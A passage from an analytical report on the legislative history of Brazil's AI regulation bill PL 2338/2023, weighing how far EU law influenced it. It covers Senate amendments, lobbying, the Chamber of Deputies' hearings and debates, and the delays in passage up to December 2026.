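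A deal between the government and the opposition then allowed the committee to vote on 5 December. According to an Agência Brasil report that Brasil de Fato republished, Gomes removed two provisions on information integrity at the opposition's request. One made risks to information integrity and the democratic process a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. The other required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment, before commercial release. The opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, said he had feared for freedom of expression. Information integrity remained in the bill as a general principle.

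The committee also took social media algorithms off the high-risk list. Valente and Martins wrote that platforms and supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro had campaigned against the rules for social networks. The change brought the bill closer to the AI Act, which does not list them as high-risk either. Someone comparing only the final texts could count this as evidence of EU influence, although the immediate cause was a domestic dispute.

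Other changes took the bill further from European ideas. The jurists had proposed strict liability for damage from high-risk systems and presumed fault for other systems, much as the European Parliament had recommended in 2020. Gomes replaced these provisions with Brazil's existing liability rules. Senator Carlos Viana proposed taking credit scoring off the high-risk list. Gomes rejected the proposal in June 2024, but the senators had removed credit scoring by December.

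The change on copyright was the largest. Article 42 of the jurists' draft let research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine protected works without permission. Other users, including companies, could do the same if they had lawful access, did not communicate the works to the public and did not compete with the works' normal exploitation. This closely resembled the EU's 2019 copyright directive but lacked its opt-out for rights holders. By December 2024 the senators had narrowed the exception and added the duty to pay rights holders. A similar demand had already appeared in Brazil's "fake news" bill on online platforms. *The Brussels Effect on Digital Platform Regulation*, which compares that bill with the EU's Digital Services Act, lists payment among the differences.

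### Who lobbied in the Senate

If the strict de jure effect produced the bill, companies facing the AI Act's costs would be expected to have asked Brazil to impose similar rules on their competitors. Valente and Martins instead describe technology companies and the CNI pressing senators and the government to reduce the bill's obligations. They write that the economic ministries also drew the government towards a weaker text late in the negotiations. They name civil society groups, researchers and workers' organisations as the supporters of strong regulation.

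In June 2024, Gomes thanked a long list of contributors, including Brasscom, which represents technology companies; Febraban, the banking federation; and ITI, an American technology trade association. He also thanked Idec and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He did not say what each had asked for, so the list is evidence that these groups had access to the process, but not that they supported the bill.

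The jurists' hearings in 2022 give a better idea of what business wanted. Andriei Gutierrez, of the digital economy association camara-e.net, favoured a law because it would bring legal certainty, but doubted that the data protection model suited AI. Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban feared that a broad definition would create uncertainty about systems that banks had used for years. Loren Spíndola, of the software association Abes, was satisfied with the definition in PL 21/2020, the lighter bill. In Senado Federal's summary of their remarks, none of them asked for parity with the EU.

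Private lobbying leaves few records, and the fullest account of it in this case comes from the companies' critics. But the timing makes the strict effect unlikely. Companies had at most begun to prepare for the AI Act when the Senate voted, so they had no established compliance costs to equalise. That could change if Congress is still debating the bill when the EU's postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

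### The precedents of the LGPD and the "fake news" bill

The LGPD is the most cited precedent for European influence on Brazilian digital law. Tech Policy Press' *The DMA's Brussels Effect Tested and Contested* describes data protection as a long-standing success for the Brussels effect, but notes that more recent Brazilian proposals diverge from their EU models.

Part of the difference is that the GDPR gives other governments a reason to match European rules. If the Commission recognises a country's data protection law as adequate, personal data can flow there freely from the EU. Saverino and colleagues find no comparable incentive in the AI Act. The LGPD shows that Brazil is willing to borrow from the EU, but the same pressure does not apply to AI.

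The bill's borrowings from the LGPD also complicate the case for convergence, because Brazil modelled the LGPD largely on a European law. The bill and the LGPD share some drafters, too. Danilo Doneda, who worked on the LGPD, led the jurists' group on supervision and enforcement. Mendes, another data protection specialist, was a visiting researcher in Frankfurt. Specialists who already knew European law could draw on it without being asked to by the EU or a multinational, as in Siegmann and Anderljung's blueprint channel.

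The closest empirical study of the mechanism, Bueno and Canaan's *The Brussels Effect in Brazil* (2024), concerns another bill, the "fake news" bill. Bueno and Canaan interviewed Brazilian experts who had played a significant part in the debate on it and analysed the interviews for recurring themes. The May 2023 version of the bill referred heavily to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but they found only a limited Brussels effect. Critics thought the European model failed to address Brazilian concerns about platforms' liability, and there were no economic or legal pressures to converge with EU law. The European debate did help Brazilians argue for democratic and human rights principles, but local politics turned the bill into a means of protecting democracy as well as fighting disinformation.

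The finding about missing pressures probably applies to the AI bill too, since it came before the same Congress in the same month and the EU offers no reward for it either. The finding about liability applies less well, because it concerns a dispute specific to platforms. The interviews also record how participants understood the process, and participants may underestimate a foreign influence they take for granted. Still, Bueno and Canaan show that a Brazilian bill can borrow heavily from an EU law without market pressure from Europe.

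Borrowing from the AI Act has continued openly in the Chamber. In its 2025 submission, Data Privacy Brasil proposed a definition of vulnerable groups and told deputies that the Act had inspired it. Its stated reason was that such groups may be less able to recognise manipulation or to challenge an unfair automated decision.

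## The dispute over the European model and the delay in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber began its work on the bill by discussing models of regulation. In May 2025 its president, Hugo Motta, announced a special committee on the Senate text, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani as chair (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025), or work plan, lists the definition of AI and the advantages and disadvantages of different regulatory approaches as the first topic for hearings. Some Brazilians want a general AI law with binding duties, as in the EU. Others think a country that mostly uses AI built elsewhere should rely on its existing regulators and on broad principles.

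### How the hearings treated the EU

The committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) analyses the 11 that had outside speakers, since the first only adopted the work plan. The study anonymises what each speaker said and doesn't count references to the EU, so it doesn't show how often speakers invoked the AI Act as a model or as a warning. The Chamber's public transcripts would allow such a count.

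Rodrigues and colleagues report that some speakers at the hearings thought copying foreign regulation was the most efficient way to build Brazil's digital sovereignty, while others wanted a national model suited to Brazilian conditions. They conclude that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian approach, distinct from American self-regulation and from a more centralised European model. That conclusion may partly reflect their own preference, since they wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, whose co-director Bruno Bioni helped draft the original bill and spoke at the hearings. They state that the study does not represent an institutional position, yet in its conclusion the organisation urges Brazil to set up its own model, based on the Constitution.

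Several ideas that the study lists as new or little explored in Congress already exist in EU law. One was to regulate foundation models separately from the systems built on them, much as the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Business speakers also proposed a safe harbour, in which companies that follow international technical standards would be presumed to comply. The AI Act gives a similar presumption to high-risk systems that follow officially recognised European standards. If these similarities reflect EU influence, a count of explicit mentions would miss it.

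Business had the largest average share of speakers per hearing, at 33.1%, ahead of government (27.7%), civil society (21.6%) and academia (15%). These figures add up to 97.4%, but the study's tables give about 17.6% for academia, which would account for the gap. The business share is probably too low, because the study counts the record industry's association and the publishers' union as civil society. It also lists Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, as civil society in one table and as private sector in another.

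### The case against a European-style law

A law like the AI Act needs regulators who can examine technical documentation, test systems and detect companies that comply only on paper. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Serra et al., 2025) argues that Brazil doesn't have them. The ANPD has far fewer resources than its European counterparts, Brazilian agencies coordinate poorly, and the country has no established system for certifying AI. A multinational can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a Brazilian start-up, so a strict law might protect large foreign companies from local competitors.

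The study, published in *Brazilian Administration Review*, covers eight jurisdictions: Brazil, Chile, China, the EU, India, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. Serra and his co-authors coded 52 documents from 2018 to 2025. They used the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's scheme to compare how each jurisdiction steers behaviour through law, technical design, market incentives and social norms. They concluded that adaptive and sectoral models support innovation better than prescriptive ones. For Brazil, they recommended starting with the rights in the LGPD and adding audit trails and measures against bias later, under a dedicated AI unit in the ANPD.

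Coding documents can show how governments design and justify their rules, but not what the rules do to innovation. The authors acknowledge that relying on public documents may underrepresent informal practices and regional differences. For the effect on innovation they turn to investment figures, which are weak support:

- **Different periods.** They contrast $25.5 billion for the UK with $8 billion for the EU. The British figure covers five years, or about $5.1 billion a year, while the text dates the EU's to 2024 alone. The UK still comes out ahead per inhabitant, but not in total.
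- **Timing.** They suggest that compliance costs may explain Europe's low investment, but none of the AI Act's duties applied in 2024. Investors may have anticipated them, but the American lead in technology investment is much older than the Act.
- **Compliance costs.** They estimate that high-risk rules could cost Brazilian firms up to 25% of operating expenses and multinationals less than 5%, without giving a source or a calculation.

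The study's classification of countries is also questionable. It praises India's gradual approach, but then groups India with Brazil and Mexico as countries that adopt global templates without adapting them. It presents Chile as a flexible alternative, although Chile's government has proposed its own risk-based AI law.

The study's best point, its argument about weak regulators, doesn't depend on any of these figures. The bill's high-risk tier would barely function if sectoral authorities lacked the staff to draw up the lists that Article 16 requires. Some speakers at the hearings also feared that the bill would overload the ANPD. Others worried about new costs and barriers to entry, or doubted that any single definition of AI could suit every sector. A diagnostic tool and a program that sorts job applications do raise different problems, and a health regulator already knows more about diagnostic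 tools than a general AI authority would.

The bill partly meets this last objection, since it leaves much of the rule-making to sectoral regulators. The objection that Brazil mainly adopts AI rather than developing it is stronger. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers, many of them based outside Brazil, whereas the bill gives deployers a larger share. A Brazilian retailer or hospital that buys a system would therefore have more to do under the bill than under a closer copy of the AI Act. This gives critics good reason to object to the bill, but little reason to object to following the EU.

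### The case for binding rules

Supporters answer that the harms the bill addresses already occur in Brazil. Speakers at the hearings cited discriminatory algorithms, illegal content made with AI and abusive treatment of consumers. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's main examples are police facial recognition and unfair credit scores. Software built abroad can cause either problem, for example by leading police to stop the wrong person.

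The other main argument is that principles alone, such as those in PL 21/2020, are hard to enforce. A principle of non-discrimination doesn't require a retailer to test its hiring tool or to explain a rejection to an applicant. The LGPD lets people request a review of decisions made solely by machine, but it doesn't guarantee a human reviewer, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. An appeal can therefore go to another machine, a problem that critics who consider existing law sufficient would need to address. The Senate text would fill this gap for high-risk uses.

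Supporters can also partly answer the objection about weak regulators, because people could enforce their rights in court instead of relying entirely on the ANPD. Serra and his co-authors treat Brazil's reliance on judges as a symptom of weak regulation, but it is also a working means of enforcement that consumer groups and public prosecutors already use. Still, courts usually act after the harm has occurred, and they can't replace the technical work that the high-risk tier depends on. The objection is therefore stronger against the duties on companies than against the rights of individuals.

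Rodrigues and colleagues report a predominant view at the hearings that protecting rights should go together with encouraging new technology, because clear rules reduce legal uncertainty. The hearings are good evidence that many speakers held this view, but they do not show that it is correct. Uncertainty would fall only once regulators had settled the high-risk lists, and some speakers complained that the bill's risk categories were unclear. Some public officials wanted lighter rules for small municipalities and start-ups, while some private-sector speakers wanted the same rules for everyone.

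### Copyright reverses the positions

On copyright, critics object that Brazil would go further than the EU by making AI companies pay for the works they train on. Many of these critics would prefer something close to the European rule. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, most technology companies said that licensing works broadly in advance was impractical. The companies proposed an electronic opt-out, similar to the one in the EU's copyright directive, that website owners could use to tell automated programs not to collect their content. They also suggested basing payment on the commercial use of a model's output, or paying through collective schemes.

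Music and publishing groups defended the Senate's chapter, arguing that companies should pay creators for mining their work to train models. The strongest reason for their position is that opting out after a model has been trained on a work doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Authors also can't easily find out which works a company used, and so claim payment, unless the company keeps records, as some experts at the hearings demanded.

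The companies' best reply is that training data come from millions of owners, many of them unidentifiable, so a duty to pay each one could favour the few companies that can negotiate at that scale. It could also push training abroad. Collective payment would reduce the advantage for those few companies but not the risk of training moving abroad. The Senate text already allows collective negotiation, so the two sides are closer on how to pay than on whether training itself should require payment.

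The committee held hearings on the subject on 2 and 9 September. Speakers included Meta, the record industry, publishers and the music collecting society Abramus. According to an official transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados, the deputies who requested a hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity ranged from Adriana Ventura, of the free-market party Novo, to Orlando Silva, of the Communist Party of Brazil. Interest in the subject therefore crosses the usual left-right divide, which may make the outcome harder to predict.

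### The EU's postponement and the Brazilian timetable

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, seven weeks after the committee's last hearing. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The final amendments confirmed the delay. They also banned AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material, as the Brazilian Senate had voted to do in 2024.

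The speakers at the hearings and Serra and his co-authors, whose article appeared on 7 November, made their argument about capacity before the proposal came out, but the proposal supports it. If the EU, with its larger budgets and long experience of product regulation, could not prepare the standards in time, Brazil may struggle too. The delay is weaker support for abandoning risk-based regulation, because the EU kept its risk tiers and most of the duties attached to them.

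Even if Brazil's bill had become law in December 2026, most of its duties would have begun only in December 2028, a year after the EU's postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Brazilian regulators could therefore watch the EU's first year of enforcement before starting their own. This weakens the complaint that Brazil would be applying an untested model, provided its regulators have enough freedom to adjust the rules. They could change the high-risk lists, but Congress would have to make most changes to the duties.

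### Why the Chamber has not voted

Rodrigues and colleagues expected the special committee's final report in December 2025. After the hearings, the committee moved on to regional seminars, which Canziani said would explore successful uses of AI in Brazil.

In the same month, the federal government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA, the proposed network of AI regulators, to cure a constitutional defect in the Senate text. Article 61 of the Constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal executive bodies, and the courts have applied it to laws that give such bodies new duties. A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, but the Senate text sets up the SIA and makes the ANPD its coordinator. The Supreme Federal Court has held that the president's signature does not cure such a defect. Without the government's bill, a company could ask the courts to strike down the enforcement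 system, which might leave the law's duties in place with no clear regulator to enforce them.

The problem grew when the senators wrote a specific Brazilian arrangement into the bill instead of continuing to let the government choose the authority. It has little to do with copying the EU.

By June 2026 a vote in the Chamber seemed close. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI regulation among the main subjects for Congress in the week of 8 June. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because, Lins reported, Ribeiro had not finished his report, other measures were blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were still under way. The agenda is blocked when certain urgent measures pass their deadline and must be voted on first. This can delay a bill for weeks, but it doesn't explain why the report was still unfinished six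 months after its expected date.

The talks with the Senate were probably the more serious obstacle. A speaker in a Senado Federal committee transcript predicted that the Chamber would certainly change such a complex text and send it back. Since the Senate can reject those changes and restore its own version, deputies have little reason to take a politically damaging vote without an agreement. Neither Motta's statement nor the reports on it identify the European model as the reason for the delay.

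In July the Chamber put the vote off until after the October elections. Startupi warned that companies faced a regulatory vacuum while also having to meet the Superior Electoral Court's demanding rules on AI in the 2026 campaign. In June the Chamber's science, technology and innovation committee had approved a separate text on AI and consumer rights, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination. If both this text and PL 2338 became law, companies could face two overlapping sets of duties.

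As of 5 December 2026, the Chamber had not voted on PL 2338/2023.

### The digital markets bill as a contrast

The Chamber has moved faster on another bill that resembles EU law. In early December 2026 it passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara aprova projeto dos mercados digitais para regular big techs* (2026) compares it to the EU's approach because it regulates large technology companies in advance, rather than after they break competition law. Like the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on "gatekeeper" platforms, the Brazilian bill aims to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, as Vilanova (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*.

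The main category in the digital markets bill is the "economic agent of systemic relevance". *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* (Andrade, 2026) reports that almost all the big technology companies could fall into it. The competition authority, Cade, would enforce the law. In the government's September 2025 version, Cade would decide which duties each company had to follow, whereas the EU law applies a fixed list of duties to every gatekeeper. The Brazilian bill therefore follows the EU's basic method more closely than its detailed rules.

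The passage of the digital markets bill suggests that resemblance to EU law is not enough to stop a bill in the Chamber. The comparison has limits, because that bill affects a small number of very large companies, while the AI bill would apply to banks, hospitals, police forces and employers. The digital markets bill also avoided the dispute over who may propose new duties for a federal agency, because the government introduced it. Motta stressed that its text forbids any interference with content moderation or freedom of expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Concern about freedom of expression had been one of the opposition's main objections to the AI bill in the Senate.

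### What changes in 2027

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, and the deputies elected in October take office the next day. Under the Chamber's rules, many unfinished bills then lapse, but those that came from the Senate or the president do not, so PL 2338/2023 and the government's bill on the SIA would both carry over.

The special committee would end with the legislature, as the Chamber's temporary committees do. If Ribeiro's report doesn't reach a vote before then, the Chamber's next president will have to decide whether to create a new committee, which could choose a different rapporteur, or to take the bill to the full Chamber by an urgency procedure. The new deputies could use the 2025 hearings, but they would not have to adopt Ribeiro's unfinished text.

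The Senate will change as well. Two-thirds of its seats were up for election in October, including those of Rodrigo Pacheco, who introduced the bill, and Eduardo Gomes, who wrote the version the Senate approved. Any agreement Motta reaches with the current senators may therefore need renegotiating with their successors.
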